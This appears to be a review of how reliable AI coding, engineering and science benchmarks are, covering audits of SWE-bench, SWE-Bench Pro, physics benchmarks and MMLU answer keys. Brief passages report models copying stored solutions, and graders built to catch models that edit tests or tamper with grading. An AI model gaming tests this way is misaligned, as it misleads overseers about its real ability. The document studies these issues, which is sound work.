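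In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the problem statement didn't. One task was to make pylint, a Python tool, read type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests import a helper function from the original programmer's solution, `get_annotation`, which the problem statement doesn't mention. A model that fixes the diagrams without a function of that name fails at the import, before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the statement left out. One statement described only one of the three bugs that the tests covered.

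Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would then score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement. A model could score above 84% if it remembered the original fixes from training.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

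In July 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these in detail and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

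OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Tests that are too strict require a particular implementation that the instructions don't mention.
- Underspecified instructions leave out something that the hidden tests check and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
- Tests with low coverage check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading instructions point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

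The engineers found low test coverage in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%, the biggest difference between the two reviews. This makes sense because an agent that studies failed attempts will mostly find tests that reject correct solutions. To find a test that accepts wrong solutions, someone has to think of one that would pass.

Lenient tests probably also help explain how models reached 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken. If every broken task rejected all solutions, no model could score above 70%. Copied solutions may also have raised scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the project's stored history of changes.

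Both audits may have missed faults. The 2026 reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro read only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445. The review of SWE-bench Verified left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, some of which could have tests that accept bad solutions.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions and a second score on a cleaner subset of its problems. Listing hidden requirements would be especially useful for code, because readers could then see whether a model failed the task or only failed to guess a function name that the tests required.

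### Tasks written by practising engineers

OpenAI's audit ended by calling for benchmarks written specifically for testing by experienced developers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes one from November 2026, with 100 tasks written by engineers in the network of Toptal, a freelancing company. Each engineer chose a codebase they knew well, wrote a short request for a change and made the change themselves. They weren't allowed to use bugs that had a public fix. Only 24 of the tasks are public.

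The graders are also new. An engineer breaks each task into weighted checks, most of which run the finished software and test its behavior. A model gets partial credit for the checks it passes. Failing a check marked as a *blocker* caps the score, and failing a *gate*, which 14 tasks have, reduces it to zero. For example, a model that passes checks worth 0.85 but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60 gets 0.60. A model that edits the project's own tests in a task where a gate forbids this gets zero.

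Before release, the build software confirmed that each grader gave the engineer's solution full marks and gave zero to the untouched code and to a change that only added a comment. The engineers also supplied an alternative correct solution for 35 tasks, which the grader had to accept, and a cheating solution for 30 tasks, which it had to reject.

The alternative solutions are the most direct check for the fault in the pylint task, but the other 65 tasks have no such check. Their graders accept the engineer's own solution. That doesn't rule out the fault, because the pylint tests that required `get_annotation` did so too.

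Seven models attempted each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%, and the other three 32–34%. The seven models' scores are much closer on some other coding benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which also uses newly written tasks, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored within a point of one another.

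Partial credit hides how rarely a model solves a task completely. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five attempts on 47 of the 100 tasks, but did so on every attempt for only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and on every attempt for 15. Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore be the better choice for an engineer who can check several attempts, and GPT-6 Astra for one who needs the first attempt to be right.

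Some of these lost marks may be due to faulty grading. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks partly because current models did poorly on them, and filtering by model performance favors faulty tasks as well as difficult ones. On the hardest task, which involves a compiler, all seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be very hard, but a broken check would also produce uniformly low scores.

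The requests are short, too, with a median of 148 words for a solution that changes 471 lines. The engineers could deliberately rely on unwritten conventions as long as a solver could find them in the code. People who already know a codebase have trouble judging whether its conventions are easy to find. A senior engineer reviewed every task, including its grader and some trial runs, but nobody outside the project has audited the graders yet. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge regrade a sample of the runs and to publish how often the judge disagrees.

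## Engineering and research tasks without a single right answer

A hidden test for a program can fail a correct solution because the test's author had one particular solution in mind. This problem is much worse in engineering, where many different designs usually meet the customer's needs. The requirements also conflict (a stronger beam is heavier and costs more), some of the data are missing or out of date, building codes set legal limits, and a sensible design leaves a safety margin for whatever the designer couldn't foresee. A benchmark maker therefore can't store one design and mark every other one wrong. Someone who knows the field has to decide in advance what makes a design acceptable and what makes one acceptable design better than another.

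### What an expert supplies besides an answer

*PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark of 85 professional tasks. In one task, a model receives a 3D drawing of an equipment hall with 128 cabinets on the floor and nothing overhead, along with floor plans, equipment schedules, schematics and design codes. It has to route cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and fire sprinklers through the ceiling space without collisions, connect every row of cabinets and every cooling unit, and keep the routes short. Positions come from the plans, sizes from the schedules and heights from a section drawing, and some of the sheets contradict each other.

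Two good engineers would draw the hall differently, so an engineer who proposes a task like this has to specify the situation, the input files, the physical and legal constraints, the quantity to optimize, a way to verify the result and the format of the finished work. A program grades the hall by looking for collisions, checking the clearances and measuring the routes.

Han and colleagues give the example of two wire schedules that both satisfy the electrical code, although one costs over 20% more to install. A grader with only yes/no criteria would give them the same score, so about half of the benchmark's tasks also have a score for cost or performance.

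Practising engineers wrote the other 44 tasks from start to finish, and a language model grades the answers using rubrics of about 21 yes/no items. One task is to write a memo correcting a cost estimate against the drawings. In its rubric, giving the right subtotal, $1,303,717.70, has a weight of 10, compared with 1 for presentation items.

The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 50.6%. Some of the shortfall may be due to flaws in the tasks. For tasks with a cost or performance score, AI agents built the project files and graders from an engineer's brief, then redesigned each task until a strong model no longer did well on it. This risks raising the share of faulty tasks, because a model can also score badly when the task itself is flawed. Experts validated the finished tasks, but nobody outside the project has published an audit.

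### Three levels of difficulty in EngiBench

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, sorted 1,760 engineering problems into three levels, which they illustrate with a drone.

- **Level 1** takes one step. A drone that uses 200 watts for 30 minutes consumes 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 joules.
- **Level 2** takes several steps. A drone flies 6 km at 30 km/h, using 180 watts on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half. Can an 8,000 mAh, 11.1-volt battery support the trip? Each half takes 0.1 hours, so the trip needs 21.6 + 18 = 39.6 watt-hours, and the battery holds 88.8.
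- **Level 3** is open-ended. The task is to design a drone delivery system for a city that balances range, payload and cost, and to justify the choices.

The problems in Levels 1 and 2 come from existing benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and from university teaching material. Level 3 has 43 problems from student modelling competitions. Zhou and colleagues started with nearly 1,000 competition problems and kept those that had official marking schemes and didn't depend on complex diagrams or large tables. A language model turned each scheme into rubrics for up to four abilities (extracting the relevant information, applying knowledge of the field, balancing objectives and handling uncertainty), and experts revised the rubrics.

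To find out why models fail, Zhou and colleagues also rewrote each Level 1 and Level 2 problem in three ways. The table shows the average accuracy of 16 models from 2024 and 2025.

| Version of the problem | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| New wording or numbers | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Relevant formulas and constants supplied | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Rewritten as pure mathematics | 89.4% | 79.2% |

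Supplying the formulas helped much less than rewriting the problems as pure mathematics. In one original problem, the model must find the length of a platform 2 m wide that sinks 1 cm under a 60 kg load. In the mathematical version, it only needs to calculate 60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1000), without having to recognize that the weight of the displaced water equals the load. The gap of nearly 13 points on Level 2 suggests that these models had more trouble setting up a calculation than doing it.

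Zhou and colleagues interpret the 5-point drop after rewording as a sign that models had memorized some of the originals or relied on surface patterns. That is plausible for problems from public sources, but they also instructed the language model that did the rewording to make the answer as difficult as possible. Some reworded problems may be harder, and a few may have become faulty despite manual checks.

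On Level 3, the models averaged 5.7 out of 10, and the best came close to 7. Humans scored 8.55 on the original problems and 8.74 on the reworded ones. This comparison favors the humans. Their answers to the original problems were award-winning competition entries, which student teams usually spend several days on, and top students wrote the answers to the reworded problems. The models answered without tools. They are all now at least a generation old, so the result shows that strong students outscored models on Level 3 in 2025, but not how large the gap is today.

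The scoring can also reward a method that nobody has tested, and better models wouldn't fix this. The highest-scoring answer that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, with an average of 9.475, is a plan for using pens on a sheep farm where pregnancies and litter sizes vary at random. An empty pen costs 1 unit a day and a missing one costs 3. The grader gave points for proposing to simulate 1,000 scenarios and choose the policy with the lowest average loss. But the model apparently had no way to run the simulation, so the grade mostly rewards a good description of the method and doesn't show whether the plan saves money.

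### Fifteen experts mark the steps

Many engineering calculations have one right answer, but a colleague who has to approve one also needs to trust the steps. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that checks both. Experts wrote its 150 templates, which cover chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that picks realistic values, such as the conditions in a chemical reactor, and writes a problem and its full solution. Because the program computes every intermediate quantity, a grader can check the steps of a solution as well as its final answer.

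Writing templates by hand avoids the extraction errors found in TPS-CalcBench's textbook problems, but an error in a template affects every problem it generates. Three experts in each branch therefore reviewed its 30 templates, mixed with four others that contained planted defects. They solved one problem from each template before seeing the stored solution. All fifteen experts rejected every planted defect, and their hand calculations came within 1% of the stored value in 459 of 504 comparable cases. Language models had already screened the templates and passed 147 of them, but a majority of the experts rejected 15 of those in the first round. Every template had unanimous approval after six rounds.

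Gull and colleagues then tested how far a program can replace such experts in marking solutions. Five models each attempted 60 problems, and three experts from the relevant branch marked each of the 300 solutions, labelling every step and intermediate value and the final answer.

Gull and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

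$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If 90% of steps are correct, two markers who label steps at random in that proportion will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. A kappa of 0.78 therefore corresponds to agreement on about 96% of the steps.

The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.966 on final answers, 0.880 on intermediate values and 0.781 on steps. Each expert also re-marked seven solutions without seeing their earlier labels, and agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.828. The disagreement between experts on steps is thus not much larger than one expert's inconsistency. This limits how well anyone can validate an automatic marker of reasoning. A program that matched an expert's step labels at a kappa of 0.78 would be doing about as well as a second expert, and the data couldn't show whether it was better.

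The automatic marker's verdict on the final answer, which only required comparing numbers, matched the experts' for 93% of the solutions. But when the final answer was right, its checks found only 36% of the flawed steps that the experts had marked. Of those flaws, 175 of 178 were calculation errors.

To test whether errors of principle would be caught, Gull and colleagues took 60 correct solutions and misstated a rule or formula in each without changing any digits. The arithmetic checks caught none of them, and four language-model judges labelled at most about a third as errors. Catching these errors still takes an expert, and missing them matters because an engineer who learns the method from such a solution will apply the wrong rule to the next problem and may get a wrong answer.

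The marker can also undervalue an answer that uses a different method, because it measures how many of the stored solution's intermediate values appear in the answer. One correct derivation got credit for only a third of the values because it validly skipped the others.

In a later comparison of eleven models, the best five scored about 97% to 99% on final answers. Each template generated 15 versions of its problem with different values, so the comparison could also measure how consistently a model solved the same problem. GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same average score, 97.2% and 96.9%, but GLM-5.3-Flash solved all 15 versions for 85% of the templates, while GPT-5.4 mini did so for only 72%. For an engineer who wants to run the same calculation many times, the share of templates solved in every version matters more than the average score.

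### Scoring between two anchors

Research problems often have no reference solution to compare with. For example, physicists at a particle collider try to identify which sprays of particles came from a top quark. No method does this perfectly, so they rank methods by how many top quarks each one finds and how many false alarms it raises.

*Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) has twelve problems without a single right answer, four from particle physics, three from astrophysics and five from neuroscience. Its scoring measures come from those fields. A model gets data and an hour to write and run code offline, and the grader scores its results on data withheld from the model.

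A raw score is hard to interpret on its own, because a score of 0.3 may be excellent on one problem and poor on another. Avanesyan and colleagues therefore ran two reference solutions for each problem. The *baseline* uses no knowledge of the field, such as always predicting the average. The *expert anchor* reproduces a published method. If the baseline scores $b$ and the expert anchor scores $e$, a model with score $s$ has covered this share of the gap:

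$$\frac{s-b}{e-b}$$

The table works this out for the best model's average score on three of the problems.

| Problem | Baseline | Expert anchor | Best model | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing autism from brain scans | 0.000 | 0.312 | 0.29 | 93% |
| Predicting how a simulated brain responds to an intervention | 0.100 | 0.715 | 0.31 | 34% |
| Identifying top quarks | 0.063 | 0.884 | 0.94 | 107% |

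The first two scores are almost equal, but 0.29 on the autism problem nearly matches the published method, while 0.31 on the simulated brain is closer to the score one would get knowing nothing.

Avanesyan and colleagues nevertheless report raw scores beside the anchors and don't use this share as their main result. When the anchors are close together, small differences look large. A raw-score gain of 0.03 adds about 10 points on the autism problem and less than 4 on the top-quark problem. Their version of the formula is also capped at 100%, which would hide how far a model beat the expert.

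At least one of the eight models tested had an average score above the expert anchor on seven of the twelve problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone beat the anchor on six of those seven, so the result depends little on picking the best model for each problem. The models did worse at estimating uncertainty in a Higgs boson measurement, at recognizing autism across different scanners, and at three problems about inferring what drives brain activity.

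The anchor is one published method that Avanesyan and colleagues reproduced on a single workstation, so a solution can beat it without beating the best specialists, who might improve on that method with a few weeks' work. Avanesyan and colleagues haven't yet tested whether experts who don't know the scores would rank the solutions in the same order.

The models' scores were also inconsistent. Each model tried every problem three times, and 88 of the 288 runs scored zero. On the problem of searching for signs of new physics, MiniMax M3's best run scored 0.94, above the expert's 0.912, but its average was 0.38.

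Scoring with a single number can reward bad science, so it needs safeguards that only someone in the field would think of. In the Higgs problem, models have to give a range for the strength of a signal, and a narrow range scores worse than a wider one that contains the true value more reliably.

Another problem is to infer the Sun's magnetic field from the spectrum of its light. Different combinations of field strength and other parameters can produce nearly the same spectrum, so a model could fit the spectrum well with the wrong parameters. The grader scores the recovery of the parameters, $R$, and the fit to the spectrum, $F$, and combines them as $\sqrt{RF}$, so even a perfect fit gets zero if $R$ is zero.

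### What a simulation can settle

Simulation lets a grader accept designs that nobody anticipated. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses it to grade 26 tasks in photonics, the engineering of devices that guide light. Sixteen require an original design, and ten require the model to reproduce a device from a published paper.

One task is to separate light of four wavelengths into four channels, using tiny optical rings that electrical heaters tune. Improving the separation may take more power, and the heat from one ring can disturb its neighbors. The model can change its design and test it a limited number of times. A separate program then rebuilds the final version, which keeps the model from tampering with the grader. The program checks each design against rules on geometry, electrical connections and temperature, and simulates only those that comply. To pass, a design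 must reach at least 95% of every performance target, such as the amount of light it transmits. As in ExpertCrowd-SWE, the makers also tested the graders on submissions that should fail.

GPT-6 Astra produced designs that satisfied the rules for all 16 original tasks, but only two met their targets. Including the published devices, it passed 5 of 26 tasks (19.2%), the same as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

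It is less clear how hard the targets are. For the original tasks, the experts built reference designs that satisfy the validity rules. This proves that a valid design exists, but not that any design can reach every target within the time and number of tests the models had. There is better evidence that the targets in the reproduction tasks can be reached, since they come from published devices. Models passed only one to three of those ten tasks.

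Any layout of rings can pass if it sorts the light well enough, but the expert still has to decide how much weight to give each goal. Suppose one design loses 1.0 decibel of light and uses 40 milliwatts, and another loses 1.5 decibels and uses 20 milliwatts. If the grader adds 0.02 to the loss for every milliwatt, the first design scores 1.8 and the second 1.9, so the first is better (lower is better). At 0.03 per milliwatt, the first scores 2.2 and the second 2.1, so the second is better. A simulation can't determine the right weight, because it depends on what the customer pays for electricity and light.

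The expert also chooses the conditions to simulate. Some of the photonics tasks test a design under up to 12 combinations of manufacturing errors to check its safety margin. None of the benchmarks described here involves building the device, so a design that passes can still fail in the factory because of an error that wasn't tested, or because the simulation leaves out something that matters in a real chip.

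Other engineers also have to be able to work with a design. *SimuVerity* (2026) has 101 tasks in Simulink, a program in which engineers model systems such as motor controllers as diagrams of connected blocks. The grader runs each model and scores its engineering performance. Experts reviewed 31 models by the best agent, all with scores of at least 70, and classified eight as severely disordered. These eight ran well, but an engineer would struggle to follow them when looking for a fault or deciding whether to approve them for use.

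## Expert-written and publicly sourced problems compared

Most science benchmarks use problems with one right answer, which their makers can either ask experts to write or collect from existing sources. New problems can be expected to be harder and less familiar to models, but also to contain more mistakes. The September 2026 audit by Ansari and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on this choice because one team checked both kinds of problem in the same subject.

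### Six physics benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues grouped three of the benchmarks as publicly sourced. UGPhysics has undergraduate exercises and PRISM-Physics has more advanced ones, and they drew 100 text-only problems at random from each. They also used the 100 PHYBench problems with published solutions. PHYBench doesn't fit the group neatly, because physics students proposed its problems, but Ansari and colleagues included it because it is about as hard as the other two.

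The three expert-written benchmarks were the 202 text-only physics problems in Humanity's Last Exam (called HLE-Physics below), the 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark, and 56 of the 70 problems in CritPt.

GPT-5.6-Sol attempted the public problems and HLE-Physics, and physicists then read only the problems on which the grader had rejected every answer. The model had up to five attempts on PHYBench and HLE-Physics and one on the other two. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the physicists read every problem regardless of how the model had done. They labelled each case a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error.

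| Benchmark | Problems | Read by physicists | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Share with benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 13% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 26% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 18% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 43% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 60% |
| CritPt | 56 | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 38% |

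The physicists found benchmark errors in 57 of the 300 public problems (19%) and 137 of the 308 expert-written ones (44%).

### The faults differ in kind

Grader errors are the most common fault in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, but they have little to do with where the problems came from. Both benchmarks use fixed rules to compare formulas, which is why the correct rope tension in PHYBench scored zero. The physicists found only three grader errors in UGPhysics and four in HLE-Physics, which both use a language model as a judge. A rule-based grader is easy to replace, and Ansari and colleagues used one model judge for all their corrected scores, but repairing a faulty problem requires a physicist.

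Some of the public problems had lost information. One PRISM-Physics problem asks how long an electron takes to travel from its source to a detector and offers 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds as answer choices, but it gives neither a distance nor a speed. The original exercise probably gave them in a part that wasn't copied.

Other problems had wrong reference answers. One UGPhysics problem asks whether a particle on a spring can return to its equilibrium position faster with less than critical damping. The reference answer is no, but a lightly damped particle released from rest passes through equilibrium after a finite time, while a critically damped one only approaches it. The reference answer would be right if the problem had asked about settling without overshooting.

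The expert-written problems had wrong answers too. In one HLE-Physics problem, an observer sees four stars, with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}$$

Relative motion changes the angles, but because they were all equal at first, $(1-\cos\theta_{14})(1-\cos\theta_{23})$ equals $(1-\cos\theta_{12})(1-\cos\theta_{34})$ for every observer. The ratio is therefore $(1-\cos 90°)/(1-\cos 135°) = 2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59. The stored answer was $-\sqrt{2}$, which a reviewer could have rejected without solving the problem, because neither $1-\cos\theta_{14}$ nor $1-\cos\theta_{34}$ can be negative.

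Missing assumptions are harder to spot. CritPt's problem about the Kitaev honeycomb model, for example, didn't say whether its coupling strengths multiply Pauli matrices or spin operators. The reviewer repaired it by writing out the energy function, summed over the lattice's three types of link and the neighboring pairs that each type joins,

$$H = -\sum_{a\in\{x,y,z\}}\;\sum_{\langle ij\rangle_a}\sigma_i^a\sigma_j^a$$

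and stating that each $\sigma$ is a Pauli matrix. This fixes the sign and size of every term, so the energy has only one possible value. The solver still has to do all the physics.

Some repairs did more than add missing information. A CMT-Benchmark problem about the quantum Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, asked which of four statements were true. It didn't specify whether the magnets form a line or a grid, or whether to count each neighboring pair once or twice, and the truth of one statement depends on both. The reviewer added this information but also reworded two other statements to make them true. The reference answer changed from "a and c" to "a, b and c". The model had answered "a and b" to the original and got the new version right. A different physicist could have repaired the same problem in a way that left statement c false.

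### Scores before and after correction

Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty problems from the public sets and HLE-Physics. In CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they repaired the faulty problems where they could and dropped three, then reran the models. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy over four attempts, except for the original CritPt score, which is Artificial Analysis's average over five attempts on all 70 problems.

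| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Problems kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 87 of 100 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 74 of 100 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 82 of 100 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 116 of 202 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 49 of 50 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 54 of the 56 reviewed |

The gains have different causes. On HLE-Physics, the model solved an average of about 95 of the 202 original problems per attempt, and about 91 of the 116 that remained after the correction. Its score rose because the correction removed 86 problems, most of which it had failed.

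Removing problems this way also favors the model used to choose them. Of the 116 problems kept, GPT-5.6-Sol had already answered 108 acceptably in the earlier run (the grader accepted 104 of these answers and wrongly rejected 4). It had also done so for 84 of the 87 problems kept in PHYBench, all 74 in PRISM-Physics and 81 of the 82 in UGPhysics. Its high corrected scores on these four benchmarks were therefore almost guaranteed. The scores of models that weren't used to choose the problems are a fairer measure. On the corrected HLE-Physics, Claude Fable 5 scored 75.7%, Kimi K3 72.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.9%, all well above their original scores.

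CMT-Benchmark and CritPt don't have this weakness, because the physicists read every problem they covered. The most surprising result is on CritPt, where GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed problems before any repairs, compared with the reported 32.3%. The repairs and the two exclusions added only 5 points. The choice of problems can't explain the gap either, because the model would still have scored 66% on the full 70 if it had failed all 14 that the physicists didn't review.

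Most of the gap therefore comes from how the two groups ran and graded the model. Tools may explain part of it, since GPT-5.6-Sol had them in the Yale runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools, and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%, so the grader and the official answers are likely causes too.

The 82.6% score also shows that a model can be marked correct on a defective problem. Only 35 of the 56 problems were sound, and solving all of them would give 62.5%, so the model must have matched the physicists' answers on at least about half of the 21 defective problems before the repairs. If a problem leaves out a convention, a solver who chooses the usual one will often be right. The model also got credit for defective problems in CMT-Benchmark. Its 61% on the original version means that the grader accepted its answers to at least a third of the 30 defective problems.

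### Why the error rates are not a fair race

Ansari and colleagues designed their audit to learn whether leading models really struggle with physics, not to compare problem sources. Several differences affect the comparison.

The physicists did not read 148 of the 300 public problems or 104 of the 202 in HLE-Physics, because the model's answers had passed. CMT-Benchmark shows that such problems can still be faulty. The 19% and 43% are therefore minimum figures, while the 60% and 38% come from reading every problem. The UGPhysics figure is the least certain, because 78 of its problems went unread. The PRISM-Physics figure is probably more complete, because its grader rejected so many correct answers that the physicists read three-quarters of the sample.

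PHYBench and HLE-Physics were checked by the most similar procedures. The model had up to five attempts at each problem, and physicists read only the failures. The rate of faulty problems was 13% for PHYBench and 43% for HLE-Physics. But HLE-Physics and CMT-Benchmark used a model filter to select problems, which raises the share of faulty ones. CritPt, which didn't select against a particular model, has the lowest rate of the three expert-written benchmarks, though it is still twice the average for publicly sourced ones.

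The expert-written problems are also harder. A research problem in condensed matter physics has more conventions to state than an exercise about a spring, so it is easier to leave one out. The reviewing standard may have differed as well. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, physicists had to make each problem complete, and a problem that needed one clarifying sentence counted as defective even if the model had understood it.

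All the models answered the public problems without tools, but GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 had tools on the expert-written ones, so it is unsafe to compare score levels across the two groups. The difference in tools probably had less effect on the error counts, because GPT-5.6-Sol had tools on only the last of its five attempts when the team was choosing which HLE-Physics problems to read.

A fair comparison would take problems of similar difficulty from both sources, use no model filter, and have physicists read every problem without knowing its origin. Nobody appears to have done this. The existing figures show that having experts write the problems didn't make these three benchmarks cleaner, but they don't show that experts write worse problems than the people who set exams.

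### How far to trust the reviewers

The reviewers for the public sets and HLE-Physics were physics PhD students. Before choosing a label, they saw the model's response and a preliminary AI-written review, which may have influenced them.

Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected problems, and the other 54 had only one reviewer. The two reviewers disagreed on 56 problems (29% of the 196), and a third reviewer settled those cases. In 34 of the 56, both reviewers agreed that the model was not at fault and disagreed only about whether the benchmark or the grader was to blame. In only 22 cases, or 11% of the problems with two reviews, did they disagree about whether the model was wrong.

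The conclusion that most rejections weren't the model's fault is therefore firmer than the division between benchmark and grader errors. This affects the comparison between sources, because 17 of the 19 disagreements in PRISM-Physics were about that division, and its 26% could easily have been several points higher or lower.

HLE-Physics had 13 disagreements over whether to label a problem "benchmark error" or "model error". If all 13 were model errors, the benchmark error count would fall from 86 to no lower than 73, or 36% of the problems. If the model still failed them, its corrected score would fall to about 71%. Both changes are noticeable, but neither overturns the result.

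CMT-Benchmark and CritPt had one reviewer per problem. Reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution, which is a good safeguard. They could use AI tools if they verified the results themselves. A reviewer who relies on a model may make the same mistakes as the model under test, and this risk is greatest on CritPt, where reviewers had no official answer to compare with.

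Some outside support comes from Anthropic, which had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements. Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts, according to Ansari and colleagues. The corrections, model and judge all differed from those behind the 87.5% result, so the close agreement is partly luck. Anthropic also benefits if its model's failures are attributed to flaws in the benchmark. Still, two teams working separately found that many CritPt problems were underspecified and that strong models could solve most of them once they were repaired.

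Faults seem to be less common in the rest of Humanity's Last Exam, since the score changes that Zhai and colleagues measured suggest that about a quarter of all its problems are faulty.

### MMLU's answer keys

Publicly sourced benchmarks have a longer record in subjects other than physics. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that students compiled from online sources, has had the most scrutiny.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 problems from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, comparing each problem with its original source where they could find it. From this sample, called MMLU-Redux, they estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's problems are faulty.

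The faults are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 problems had one, most often a wrong answer in the key. Ten leading models scored 55–60% on the virology problems as published and 86–93% on those without faults. More than 20% of the college chemistry problems also had faults.

Copying caused many of these faults. When a chemistry problem ran over several lines, software sometimes turned part of the problem into option A and dropped option D. An econometrics problem refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. Professional law problems don't specify that US law applies.

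A more recent study used models to find wrong answer keys, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU problems to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 problems, all 12 models chose the same option, which differed from the answer key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

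In one problem, an American imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both net exports and GDP fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because GDP counts only what a country produces.

Unanimous objections were rarely mistaken here, but they caught only 34 of the 85 wrong answer keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected among these problems.

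The overlap gives a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. The expert review had found 34 of the 63 wrong keys that the models exposed, or 54%. If the 85 wrong keys it found are 54% of the total, there are about 85 / 0.54 ≈ 158, or 3% of the 5,406 problems. This assumes that the experts checked the same problems and that the two methods are independent. Both probably find obvious mistakes more easily, so the real number is likely to be higher. The estimate also leaves out problems that are unclear but have a defensible key.

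On harder problems, agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because models often make the same mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two models were both wrong on a question in MMStar, a set of image-based problems, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with about 26% expected by chance. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three suspicious problems in GPQA's expert-written Diamond subset. Only one had independent evidence of a wrong answer key. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

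### "Platinum" benchmarks

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks of mathematics, logic, reading and other skills. They call the cleaned sets *platinum* benchmarks because a perfect model could score 100% on them. They gave the problems to several leading models and checked by hand every problem that at least one model got wrong, correcting wrong answer keys and removing badly written problems.

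Reviewers removed 26 of 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and corrected the answer to one more. They removed 27 of 300 from SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, and corrected the answers to three more. They removed only 2 of 270 from a sample of MMLU's high-school mathematics problems, which come from exam material. People wrote the GSM8K and SVAMP problems specifically to test models, so the difference fits the idea that exam problems start out with fewer errors. But this is only one exam set, and MMLU's virology problems are evidence against the idea.

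On most of the 15 benchmarks, faulty problems explained more than half of the models' failures, though some real failures remained. The counts of faulty problems are again minimums, because Vendrow and colleagues didn't inspect problems on which every model's answer was marked correct.

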